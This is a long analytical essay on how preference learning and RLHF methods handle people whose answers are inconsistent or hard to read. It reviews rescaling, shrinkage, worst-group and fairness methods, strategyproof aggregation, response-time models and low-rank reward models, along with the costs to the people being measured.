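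Ghafouri and colleagues therefore sort answers rather than people. They would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, treat preferences constructed on the spot as weak evidence, and keep genuine preferences even when they are not fully settled. A fourth category covers measurement failures. One annotator gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that just repeated the prompt, probably because she hadn't read it carefully the first time. They argue that a better noise model couldn't handle all this, because it doesn't separate an answer with no information about values from one whose information depends on the framing. That seems right, but their sorting depends on how well they judge the content. For example, they treat inconsistent ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes, though a lonely user might care a good deal about how a chatbot says hello.

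A person can also have no opinion on a question but still have a stake in the outcome. Converse's least stable question was whether government or private companies should handle things like housing and electric power. People who had never thought about it still paid rent and electricity bills. A system can reasonably ignore their answers, but it would be wrong to conclude that the outcome doesn't matter to them.

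### Muddle

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, builds a discount into a proposal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky uses "muddle" for wishes that contradict themselves. For example, someone might not want a banana if she got one, but complain if she didn't. A "minor, muddled preference" held by 60% of humanity might then lose to a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10%. (The 60% also care less in this example, so it doesn't show how much muddle alone should cost them.)

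As people's preferences become more confused, the AI discounts their requests for action more steeply than their objections, so they keep more power to stop things than to start them. When the confusion is too great, the AI leaves the question open and either calls a programmer or shuts down.

Discounting muddle as Yudkowsky defines it is hard to object to, because no outcome would satisfy a wish that contradicts itself. But the proposal also discounts "spread", which means that the AI can't predict what someone would want. Spread includes cases where the answer is fixed but unknown, or too hard to compute. Discounting this kind of spread reduces people's influence because of the AI's limits, not because of any confusion in what they want. That may matter little for an AI that can inspect a complete readout of someone's brain, which Yudkowsky allows for, but it matters much more for a reward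 model with 20 comparisons from each person. Yudkowsky calls muddle and spread ad hoc and expects better principles to replace them.

### Who gets to sound clear

Political theorists have argued about a similar discount in democracies. Deliberative democrats want citizens to settle disagreements by giving each other reasons. Sanders (1997), in *Against Deliberation*, objects that people don't get an equal hearing. Sanders cites jury studies in which women, people who weren't white and poorer people spoke less and rarely became foreman. If those findings are right, a clear and confident argument is partly a sign of status, and a learner that gives such arguments more weight will reproduce those differences in status. Sanders proposes giving more room to testimony, in which people tell their own stories without having to argue for a common position. Rollo, in *Everyday Deeds*, goes further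 and argues that privileging speech at all excludes political actors who don't speak.

One reply is that an annotator works alone, so nobody can interrupt her, and her click looks like everyone else's. The objection therefore applies mainly to systems that learn from what people write. It also doesn't show that every answer should count in full, because answers picked at random dilute the real preferences of poor and rich people alike. Sanders does give us a reason not to treat fluency as a measure of how much someone cares.

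The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) raises the deeper difficulty that people may lack shared words for what has happened to them. Fricker describes Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits and had to explain why she had quit, she gave the vague answer that it was for personal reasons, even though her preference was clear, and the claim failed.

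Extra weight wouldn't have helped Wood, because a weight makes a known preference count for more, and her form didn't show what her preference was. Not every vague answer comes from an experience the person has no name for, either. But Wood's conduct was much clearer than her form, since she gave up a job she had held for years. A learner that considered both would at least have had grounds to ask her more.

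### No preference, or no reading?

In each of these disputes, whether a discount is fair depends on whether the answer was uncertain because the person had no preference or because the learner couldn't read it. Developers can often find out, but not from a single changed answer. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, ran 53 surveys that asked the same two-way question twice within minutes, with other questions in between. On average, 23% of people changed their answer. Better wording made little difference. Jenke and King doubt that missing preferences explain most of the changes, and they attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people respond. Even Ana, who picks her preferred answer 88% of the time, would change her answer on 21% of repeats.

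Suppose that 10% of people have no preference and change their answer half the time, while the other 90% have a preference and change their answer 20% of the time. Overall, 23% of answers would change, as in the surveys. Dropping everyone who changed their answer would remove more than three people with a preference for each person without one.

A better test is to change how the learner gathers preferences and see whether the uncertainty goes away. Developers can reword the question, show answers that differ more, or look at what the person does instead of what she writes. If she then answers consistently, the preference was probably there all along. If she keeps wavering, they can offer her a "no preference" button or attach a small bonus to one option, which she will take if she is indifferent.

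Someone whose preference is unclear because she is torn may still care about the outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that standard models assume people can rank any two options, and so neglect values that have no common scale. A woman choosing between a job abroad and caring for her father at home might waver for weeks, and an extra $100 for either option wouldn't settle it, as it would if she were indifferent. A system shouldn't count her preferences for less on the assumption that she doesn't care, but it shouldn't choose for her either.

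When the tests are too expensive or give no clear result, keeping the answer is usually safer than dropping it. In a large set of two-way comparisons, random answers pull the result toward 50% but don't change which option is ahead, while dropping real preferences can. Keeping the answer is riskier with ratings on a scale, where random answers can shift the average, and with small panels, where a few random answers can decide the vote.

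## Changing the weights, and what that costs

Developers who keep every inconsistent person's answers still have to decide how much weight to give them. Reweighting existing data is cheaper than collecting more, but it can't always show why people's choices are inconsistent. In the earlier 40/60 population, the wavering 60%'s choices could reflect noise, in which case Y is better on average, or near-indifference, in which case X is better. Any rule that uses only choices between X and Y will pick the same winner in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

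### Putting everyone on the same scale

One correction rescales each person's estimated utilities so that her favorite option scores 1 and her least favorite scores 0. Consistency then no longer makes anyone's preferences look stronger. In the 40/60 population, averaging the fitted utilities favored X, but after rescaling, X averages 0.4 and Y averages 0.6. This is the right result if the 60% choose noisily. If they are nearly indifferent, rescaling makes their preference of a sixth of a unit look as strong as anyone else's, and choosing Y leaves the average person 0.3 units worse off than choosing X.

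An option that everyone hates would make rescaling more accurate. Suppose that the less preferred of X and Y is worth 0 to each person, and that everyone values a third option, Z, at −5. The difference between X and Y is then a sixth of the range for the consistent 40%. For the other 60%, it is also a sixth if they are noisy, but only about 3% if they are nearly indifferent. Rescaling therefore correctly picks Y if they are noisy and X if they are nearly indifferent. But this works only because everyone dislikes Z equally, and developers can't verify that from comparisons. They would also struggle to measure how bad Z is, because a consistent person would choose it over X only about once in 65 million comparisons. To measure it, they would need to add options of intermediate quality.

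*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) rescales rewards to train language models. The method it modifies has a model write several answers to a prompt, subtracts the batch's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The modified version instead uses the average and standard deviation of all past rewards from people in the same preference group. An answer that earns 0.5 then counts as a success for a group that usually gives 0.3 and as a failure for one that usually gives 0.8.

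In one test, a model had to pick the next movie a person watched from a short list. Accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.7%, but the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups narrowed only from 12.5 to 11.3 points. A rival method for personalizing models reached 75.3% but widened the gap to 23.2 points, so average accuracy does not reliably show whether a method helps the worst-served group.

Rescaling may not have produced the improvement. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the ordinary method learns less from groups that are satisfied 10% or 90% of the time than from a group satisfied half the time, but their formula gives exactly the same imbalance. The benefit may come mostly from averaging over a longer history. Their method can also exaggerate weak preferences, because dividing by a very small standard deviation magnifies differences that a group hardly cares about.

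### Taking noisy answers at face value

Another option is to drop shrinkage. In the earlier example, where a single learner chose for Ana (reliability 0.9) and Ben (0.3), shrinkage made Ana's gain three times Ben's.

Without shrinkage, the learner adds Ana's and Ben's measured values. Ben's vary more because of their larger errors, which gives him more influence over the choice and exactly offsets his weaker evidence. The total has a standard deviation of 2.11, and each person's real utility has a covariance of 1 with it, so each gains 1 / 2.11, or 0.47, per unit of selection pressure. Keeping the shrunken estimates and giving Ben's three times the weight of Ana's has the same effect. Developers could also give Ben's estimates between one and three times the weight of Ana's.

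| Weight on Ben's shrunken estimate | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total (rounded separately) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal shrinkage) | 0.82 | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 3 (no shrinkage) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.95 |

Removing shrinkage entirely lowers the total by about 13%. Ana loses 0.35 and Ben gains 0.20. Doubling Ben's weight looks like a better tradeoff, since it gives him 70% of that gain with about 40% of the loss.

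The correction matters more when Ana and Ben disagree. If their utilities correlate at −0.5, removing shrinkage turns Ben's loss of 0.16 into a gain of 0.27 and reduces Ana's gain from 0.78 to 0.27.

Equalizing the gains greatly reduces their total when one person is extremely hard to read. If Ben's reliability were 0.05 and the two people's utilities were unrelated, removing shrinkage would leave each of them with a gain of 0.22 and cut the total by 55%, because Ben's errors would mostly determine the choice. Removing shrinkage also doesn't help someone who has her own learner, because her options stay in the same order and the learner picks the same one.

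### Putting the worst-off group first

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) adapts a rule from social choice theory that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. The method first sorts annotators into groups by assigning each person to whichever of several reward models best explains her choices, refitting the models, and repeating until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of chatbot training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward.

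To show why this might be needed, they had GPT-4 simulate annotators with conflicting tastes. A single reward model predicted a group's choices with 70.4% accuracy when the two groups were equally large, but only 42% when the other group outnumbered it ten to one. They then compared trained chatbots' answers with the untrained model's. After ordinary training on the ten-to-one data, the chatbot won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With the worst-group rule, it won 57.5% and 60%, respectively. The test used only 50 prompts, so the majority's small improvement could be chance.

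The worst-group rule has to compare how well off different groups are, but utilities fitted to comparisons have an arbitrary zero and unit. Shirali and colleagues prove that this rules it out, because it can rank answers differently under sets of rewards that fit the data equally well. Of the ways to combine rewards that they consider, only a weighted average avoids this problem. But they assume everyone is equally consistent, and without that assumption the weighted average is ambiguous too.

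Other worst-group methods protect the group whose choices the model predicts worst, and a group that answers at random can dominate these methods completely. A common measure of error is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option a person chose. The best possible prediction for people who toss coins is 50%, so their average loss can't fall below ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose that a second group picks X 95% of the time, and let r be the model's score for X minus its score for Y. The average losses are

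coin-tossers: ln(1 + e^(−r)) + 0.5r

consistent group: ln(1 + e^(−r)) + 0.047r.

At r = 0, both groups' losses are 0.69. Setting r to 3 would reduce the consistent group's loss to 0.19 but raise the coin-tossers' to 1.55. A model trained to minimize the larger loss therefore stays at r = 0 and never learns that anyone prefers X, even if the coin-tossers are 1% of the population and don't care which answer they get.

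The remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that any model could achieve for that group. The difference is called regret. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) attributes this proposal to Agarwal and Zhang (2022). The coin-tossers start with a regret of 0 and the consistent group with 0.50. Minimizing the larger regret therefore raises r to about 1.1, and the model predicts that people will choose X 75% of the time. Hastings and colleagues prove that, with squared error and a flexible enough model, minimizing the largest regret brings predictions as close as possible to people's true average answers in the group where the predictions are furthest off. They ran their experiments on synthetic data and photographs of celebrities, so how well this works for preference data is unknown.

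Minimizing the largest regret solves the problem of coin-tossers but doesn't help a noisy majority. In the 40/60 population, it gives a gap of 0.82 in favor of X, almost twice the 0.44 from ordinary pooling. The 60% choose so nearly at random that predicting 50% for them, which ignores their preference entirely, produces a regret of only 0.03. The method therefore treats them as having little to lose, which makes the original problem worse if they care as much as everyone else.

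### Equal accuracy and separate models

Developers can also require the reward model to treat groups alike. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) fits a reward model to people's comparisons while limiting how far its results may differ between demographic groups. In the simplest version, the average probability the model gives to people's actual choices must be nearly the same for every group. During training, a penalty grows while the model breaks the limit.

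Differences in noise cause trouble here too. Suppose one group consists of people like Ana, who picks her preferred answer 88% of the time, and another of people like Ben, who does so 62% of the time. A perfect model would assign an average probability of 0.79 to the choices of Ana's group and 0.53 to those of Ben's. Treating Ben's group as perfectly consistent would raise its figure to 0.62, the highest it can go. To satisfy the constraint, the model has to predict Ana's group less accurately, overstate how decisive Ben's group is, or both. This matters less if demographic groups are about equally noisy, as Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of PRISM suggests.

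Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues trained on PRISM and found that one small model then relied much less on stereotypes when answering ambiguous questions. Its bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8, with almost no change in accuracy. But they compared it with the original language model, so training on PRISM without their constraint might have achieved part of this improvement. The lower score also doesn't show that PRISM's participants would like the model's answers better.

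Another approach is to use more than one set of scores. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) sorts people by the kinds of answers they preferred and trains a separate reward model for each cluster. In a controlled test, accuracy rose from 46.9%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, to 67.9%, and the gap between groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The group whose preferences had been predicted most accurately ended up with the lowest accuracy of the three, although its own accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.5%. The paper describes two groups as minorities, but all three had 20 members, so the test doesn't show what happens to a group that is outnumbered.

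Separate models take a lot of storage, and developers may not know which one a new user needs. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to keep the benefit of separate models in a single one. They first train a specialist for each group, then train one model to reproduce the specialists' score gaps. That model personalizes its predictions using a user's identity and past choices, so it needs group labels only during training.

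On one benchmark, PAFO predicted minority users' choices with 75.0% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for ordinary training, and was also slightly more accurate for the majority. On a second, it raised minority accuracy from 31.5% to 74.5% and left majority accuracy unchanged. However, a simpler method, giving minority users' data up to 30% more weight in a personalized model, reached minority accuracy of 73.3% on the first benchmark and 72.7% on the second. PAFO's lead on the first amounts to five more correct predictions out of 300. On the second, the simpler method, unlike PAFO, lowered majority accuracy by about two points.

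The table shows whose preferences researchers used to test these methods.

| Method | Source of the preferences | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group rule (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Simulated annotators | Predicted choices, and GPT-4's judgments of answers |
| Fairness constraints (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues) | Real people in PRISM | Stereotyping and toxicity |
| Separate reward models (Gopinadh and colleagues) | 60 simulated raters | Predicted choices |
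| Specialists combined into one model (Zhao and colleagues) | 600 simulated users | Predicted choices |
| Rescaling by group (Wang and colleagues) | Real viewing, listening and review records, and seven invented personas | Predicted movies, and the quality of generated text |

Only two of the five methods were tested on real people's data, and neither test measured whether people whose preferences are hard to read ended up better off. Zhao and colleagues' simulated users always prefer the answer that best fits their tastes, so the results apply to people with unusual preferences, not to people with inconsistent ones. Inconsistent people would still gain less with separate models, since Ben gained less than Ana even with his own learner.

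### Counting each person once

Pooled training gives more influence to people who label more. Developers can remove this extra influence by dividing the weight of each label by the number of labels its author supplied. At Anthropic in 2022, this would have removed the Mechanical Turk workers' four- to sixfold advantage over the freelancers. The drawback is that if a careless person supplied only two labels, those two would together count as much as another person's 200.

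This wouldn't change the result in the 40/60 population if everyone had supplied the same number of labels. X would still get 61%. To count people instead of labels, developers have to work out which answer each person prefers and then hold a vote. If each person compares X and Y five times and the system takes the majority answer as that person's vote, X still wins with 57%, because the system misreads 28% of the noisy group. Y wins only once everyone has answered at least 15 times, and that assumes their answers are independent. If the 60% are nearly indifferent, a vote that Y wins picks the worse option, just as rescaling did.

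With more than two answers, developers also need a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule, which pooled training resembles, rewards broad acceptability over strong support, which critics say leads to bland answers. The rule is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which language models produce in large numbers. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and developers add a paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. A's Borda score (its chance of beating a random alternative) stays at 0.6, but B's rises from 0.4 to 0.7 because B always beats its paraphrase. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

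The Copeland rule counts how many alternatives an answer beats in a majority vote. A beats both B and B's paraphrase, so A still wins. But the rule treats a 51% majority like a 99% one, and it discards even more information about how much people care. It also protects noisy people only if the system counts the majorities from preferences it has read correctly.

Shirali and colleagues found similar problems in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They grouped people by political leaning and treated the four possible responses, from very likely to not at all likely, as competing options. Borda ranked the third response first, although every group ranked it second or third. Changing how often each response appeared in comparisons was enough to change the winner.

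### Assigning people to groups

Most of these corrections require developers to put people into groups, and a bad grouping can remove the benefit. When Wang and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, the improvement disappeared. Demographic groups are the easiest to define, but demographics explained almost none of the differences in consistency in Ghafouri and colleagues' data. A correction that makes men and women, or rich and poor, equally influential could leave inconsistent people in every group as badly served as before.

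Developers can group people by their choices instead, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, and this worked perfectly on their simulated annotators. But the method is least accurate for the people who are hardest to read. If two groups have opposite preferences between X and Y and each person has answered five times, the system puts Ana in the wrong group about 1% of the time and Ben 28% of the time. When Ben is in the wrong group, his answers help train a model for people who want the opposite of what he wants. Gopinadh and colleagues' clusters matched the true groups only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the groups were designed to be distinct.

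Small groups also make it hard to tell which group a model predicts worst. Suppose a model predicts ten groups' choices equally well, at 70%, and developers estimate its accuracy from 20 comparisons per group. The lowest of the ten estimates will typically be about 54% by chance alone. A method that focuses on the worst group will then favor whichever group happened to get that estimate. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues' fairness guarantee likewise depends on the smallest group. The part of its margin of error that comes from limited data is ten times as large for a group with 100 comparisons as for one with 10,000.

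Larger groups are easier to measure but combine people who want different things. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between groups of movie watchers was smallest with about 20 groups, and that accuracy fell when they used so many groups that each had too little data. The best number will depend on the dataset, and someone with rare tastes may not fit any group large enough to measure.

### When people can gain by misreporting

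A new rule for combining preferences also changes what people gain by misreporting them. Suppose a woman values three options at 1, 0.8 and 0. Under rescaling, she can help her favorite by pretending she values the second option at 0. Under a worst-group rule, people may gain by making their group look badly off.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes labelers' incentives to misreport their preferences. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can expect to do better by misreporting, whatever the others do. The paper proves that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximizes average welfare is strategyproof. In its worst case for the second method, one labeler disagrees strongly with everyone else. By exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about, this person can steer the system to a result with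 almost no value for the group.

Preventing all such manipulation can greatly reduce average welfare. With k labelers, any fully strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average, or a tenth with ten labelers. The proof uses a theorem from voting theory that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can be terrible for everybody else, and collecting more data doesn't fix this.

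As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using the median of people's preferences on each feature of an answer. Suppose five people's weights on brevity are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the fifth person claims 50 instead of 5, the average rises from 3 to 12, but the median stays at 3. With enough data, people have little to gain by misreporting under this method, and average welfare approaches the best possible level as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. These guarantees assume that the system can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for features like length and level of detail.

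A median also gives no extra weight to strong preferences. If three people each put a weight of −1 on brevity and two people each put a weight of 5 on it, the average is 1.4 but the median is −1, so three people's mild dislike of short answers overrides two people's strong liking for them.

The theorems show what a determined person could do, but not that annotators do it. Someone paid to rate chatbot answers usually has little to gain from exaggerating. The risk is greater when a system learns from public ratings and organized groups care about the result. If developers corrected for noise by measuring people's consistency and scaling up the preferences of anyone who seemed inconsistent, a person could gain influence by answering the test questions carelessly or at random.

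## Reading people better, and what that costs them

Reweighting changes how people share the benefit of what a learner already knows, while better evidence can increase the total benefit. In the earlier example, a learner with good evidence about Ana and weak evidence about Ben picks a single option for both. If it read both people's preferences perfectly, Ben's gain per unit of selection pressure would rise from 0.27 to 0.71, Ana's would fall from 0.82 to 0.71, and the total would grow from 1.10 to 1.41.

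Ana loses even though the learner now estimates her preferences more accurately too. Part of her 0.82 came from its poor estimates of Ben's preferences, which led it to choose mostly by hers. With better estimates, it passes over some options that she loves and he hates. Her loss is 0.28 instead of 0.11 if they tend to disagree, with utilities that correlate at −0.5. She loses nothing if their utilities correlate at 0.5 or if each of them has a separate learner.

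Developers will rarely get perfect evidence, but they can ask Ben more questions. If his errors are independent, n times as much evidence raises his reliability from ρ to nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The table shows the effect when Ana's reliability stays at 0.9 and her tastes are unrelated to Ben's.

| Evidence about Ben | Ben's reliability | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 1.10 |
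| 2.3 times as much | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| 5.4 times as much | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 1.26 |
| 21 times as much | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.34 |

Doubling Ben's weight, as in the previous section, raised his gain to 0.41, but it cut Ana's to 0.62 and the total to 1.04. Asking him 2.3 times as many questions instead raises his gain slightly more and lowers Ana's by less than a third as much. But matching Ana's reliability takes 21 times as many questions.

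### Whom to ask next

A learner needs to ask many more questions as a person's consistency, β, falls. Suppose it wants to be about 99% sure which of two answers a person prefers, when the person values one a full unit more than the other. It needs about 5 questions if β is 2, 20 if β is 1, 75 if β is 0.5 and 300 if β is 0.25. Among inconsistent people, halving β roughly quadruples the number. Their chance of choosing the answer they prefer is then only about half as far above 50%, so the random error must also be halved, which takes four times as many answers.

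Asking everyone the same number of questions therefore wastes some on Ana and teaches the learner too little about Ben. The learner can instead stop questioning each person once it is confident enough about their preferences. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) tested early stopping on questions of fact. On one dataset, it reached 88% accuracy with an average of 6 experts per item, compared with 12 when every item got the same number.

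In the two-person example, a developer who cared only about the total would also choose to ask Ben, because doubling the evidence about him raises the total by 0.07, compared with 0.02 for Ana. But if Ben's reliability is below about 0.05, another round of questions reveals so little about him that asking Ana again raises the total more. A learner focused only on the total would stop asking the people who are hardest to read, so somebody has to decide that they are worth the extra questions.

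*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a limited number of questions among many people. An AI model first guesses each person's preferences from a profile. The method then estimates where those guesses are most likely to be wrong and asks its questions there. Developers can also give extra priority to people whose preferences the model guesses badly, or to a group they choose. With answers to 20% of the comparisons, the method raised the average accuracy score for the worst-read tenth of people from about 77 or 78 out of 100 to about 87. Picking questions at random raised it to about 82.

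Giving the worst-read people extra priority added at most 0.3 points, presumably because the method already directed questions to them. When the developers instead doubled the weight on a random tenth of people, that tenth received over a third of the questions and scored 9 to 10 points higher, while the average score and the score of the worst-read tenth both fell.

These people were mostly synthetic, and the method treats a single answer to a comparison as final. That works for someone with firm but unusual tastes, whose preferences a model guesses wrong, but not for Ben, whose single answer would be wrong 38% of the time.

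### What a pause can reveal

Asking more questions of the same kind can't distinguish Ben from Carla, who chooses consistently but hardly cares. Timing their choices might distinguish them.

Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model. A person's leaning wanders at random but drifts toward the option she values more, at a speed v equal to the difference in utility. She decides when the leaning reaches a boundary at distance b on either side, so b measures her caution. This gives

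chance of picking the better option = sigmoid(2 × b × v)

average decision time = (b / v) × tanh(b × v).

The function tanh roughly equals its input for small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β equal to 2b. Ben has b = 0.25 and v = 1, while Carla has b = 1 and v = 0.25. The product bv is the same for both, so their choices look alike, but Carla takes 16 times as long on average. In this model, Ben is inconsistent because he is hasty, while Carla is inconsistent, despite being careful, because the choice barely matters to her.

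Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together can reveal a population's average utility, even if each person answers anonymously and only once. Choices alone can't do this. In data from 98 people who chose between smaller payments now and larger ones later, adding response times slightly raised the similarity between the estimated and target preferences, from about 0.994 to 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match.

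The proof allows people to want different things but assumes they all have the same b, and so the same consistency. It therefore leaves out the difference between Ben and Carla. Similarly, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the boundary at ½ for everybody, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) assumes a single reward function.

A system that tracked who gave each answer could estimate b for each person, but only relative to that person's noise level in the model, which researchers usually set to 1 for everyone. If someone's v, b and noise all double, her choices and response times stay the same. So response times can distinguish haste from indifference, but not a distracted person who cares a lot from a focused person who cares less. Someone reading in a second language will also take longer for reasons unrelated to preference, and a system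 that didn't account for this would treat her as nearly indifferent.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing speeds between people by ranking each annotator's own comparisons from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to put larger gaps between the scores of two answers when that annotator chose between them faster. In simulations, it matched ordinary training with 61 to 83% of the data. The method can show which of Ben's preferences are strongest, but not whether his strongest preference is stronger than Ana's.

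Response times didn't help on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times were too noisy because workers also had to rate and justify their choices. Asking workers whether their preference was slight or clear improved accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The largest improvement, 3.0 points, came from treating agreement among annotators as a sign of a strong preference. That is risky for people with unusual tastes, because when one person disagrees passionately with three others, the comparison looks the same as if nobody cared much.

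### Placing a newcomer from a few answers

New users won't answer hundreds of questions. Low-rank reward models try to place them from a few answers by borrowing from what other people's answers have in common. Developers learn a small set of basis functions, each of which scores answers according to one pattern of preference, and describe each person by the weights she puts on them:

her reward for an answer = w₁ × (basis 1) + w₂ × (basis 2) + …

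For a newcomer, the learner keeps the basis functions fixed and estimates only her weights.

*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) shows how much sharing can reduce the number of measurements needed from each person in a related model. Each person prefers items close to her own ideal, and everyone perceives the distances between items in the same way. If items have ten features and the measurements are exact, someone on her own must supply 65 measurements, 55 to establish how she perceives items and 10 to locate her ideal. If 55 people share the first task, 11 measurements each can be enough. Noisy choices require more, but sharing still reduces the number each person must supply.

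*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to infer a user's weights. In Freedman's own test, 86 to 91% of answer pairs were ordered correctly, but the test used simulated people whose preferences followed the chosen basis functions exactly.

Real people's individual preferences have been much harder to learn. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. The personal part did not reliably improve accuracy on either PRISM or Community Alignment. For Community Alignment users the model hadn't seen before, fitting the personal part to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even 50 comparisons gave no improvement over the shared part alone.

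Some of the earlier optimism came from a bug in the public code for a well-known low-rank method. Rejected answers contained stray brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify them without learning anything about preferences. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the bug, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

Their result could mean that people in these datasets mostly want the same things from a chatbot, which would reduce the worry about legibility. It could also mean that their method misses subtler differences. The method did recover strong personal preferences that the researchers planted in PRISM, but they acknowledge that it might not detect weaker ones.

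A shared basis fits people badly when their preferences are missing from the other users' data. If the basis functions capture only brevity and warmth, no number of comparisons will let the model represent someone who mainly wants answers grounded in scripture. Technical choices can exclude people too. The method with the bug also forbids negative weights. In a simulation with one basis function, it predicted choices at about chance level because it couldn't represent people who disliked what others liked. Allowing negative weights, which a dissenter like Dora needs, raised accuracy to 89%.

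*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to give more weight to people it predicted badly. The model reached 65% accuracy on PRISM, about one point above a single pooled model, but only 38% for the worst-predicted tenth of people. Much of that drop may be chance. A model that was equally accurate for everyone, at 65%, would still average about 38% for the worst tenth if tested on ten comparisons per person.

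### Asking differently

Developers can also repeat some questions to see how stable a person's answers are, but a few repeats aren't enough to classify her. Ana would give the same answer twice 79% of the time and Ben 53%, so with ten repeated questions Ben will quite often look as steady as Ana.

A "don't know" button helps only if the system can distinguish people's reasons for pressing it. Someone with no preference can safely count for less on that question, someone who finds the question confusing needs a clearer one, and someone who would rather not say should be left alone. Three buttons, one for each reason, would make this possible. With a single button, a system that drops every "don't know" could reduce poorer people's influence, since they give that answer more often in surveys.

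An interviewer can follow up on a vague answer like Carmita Wood's. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built AI models of people from two-hour interviews. The models reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Their accuracy also varied less between racial and ideological groups than that of models given only demographic descriptions. Interviews still favor people who like to talk, but answering questions takes less skill than writing good instructions unprompted.

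Processing old answers more cleverly seems to help less. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a model reorganize 100 people's answers to the 500-question survey into profiles of each person's background, way of deciding and values. Predictions improved by about 1.2 percentage points. Letting the model make bolder inferences about people brought no detectable improvement.

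Developers lack more basic evidence about what dialect speakers prefer. To get it, they need speakers to write the prompts and choose between the answers, instead of translating a benchmark and keeping its original labels. This would also show how many speakers want replies in the dialect.

### When someone else has to answer

Babies and many people with severe cognitive disabilities can't answer questions in any form, so a learner has to rely on their behavior or on a proxy who knows them. Evidence on proxies comes mostly from medicine. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which relatives and other surrogates predicted which treatments a patient would want. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, and they did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed the matter with them beforehand. Researchers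 could check these predictions only because the patients could answer, and proxies may do worse for someone who has never been able to state a preference.

A proxy's errors also differ from Ben's in that they may all lean the same way. Suppose a care home uses a learner to set its evening routine, and one aide answers for herself and for five residents who can't speak. If she tends to believe that they want whatever makes her shift easier, the learner will count her interests six times. Asking her more questions will make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

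Asking several proxies with different interests, such as a daughter and a night nurse, helps more. So does watching whether a resident settles or becomes distressed after a change. The learner should treat all of this as uncertain evidence about the resident's interests and keep it separate from what the proxies want for themselves.

### Who pays for the extra evidence

If a comparison takes 30 seconds, 20 of them take ten minutes. Ben would need 21 times as many to match Ana's reliability, which would take him three and a half hours. Paid annotators can charge for that time, but ordinary users usually can't. A chatbot that interrupts people whenever it is unsure will therefore be most annoying to the people it already serves worst, and some of them will leave.

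*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) raises a related concern about assigning hard cases to some labelers and easy ones to others. It suggests that developers monitor who gets which cases and set aside part of the budget to vary the assignments. Similar monitoring could show whether a few users are answering most of a chatbot's clarifying questions.

Reading people better also reduces their privacy. To estimate Ben's consistency, a system has to know which answers are his, and to place him on a shared basis, it has to keep his weights. Echenique and colleagues' method avoids the need for identities by assuming that everyone is equally consistent. Some people who are hard to read may prefer it that way. A migrant without papers could have good reason to give vague answers about where she lives and works, and a system that kept probing until it understood her would make her worse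 off.

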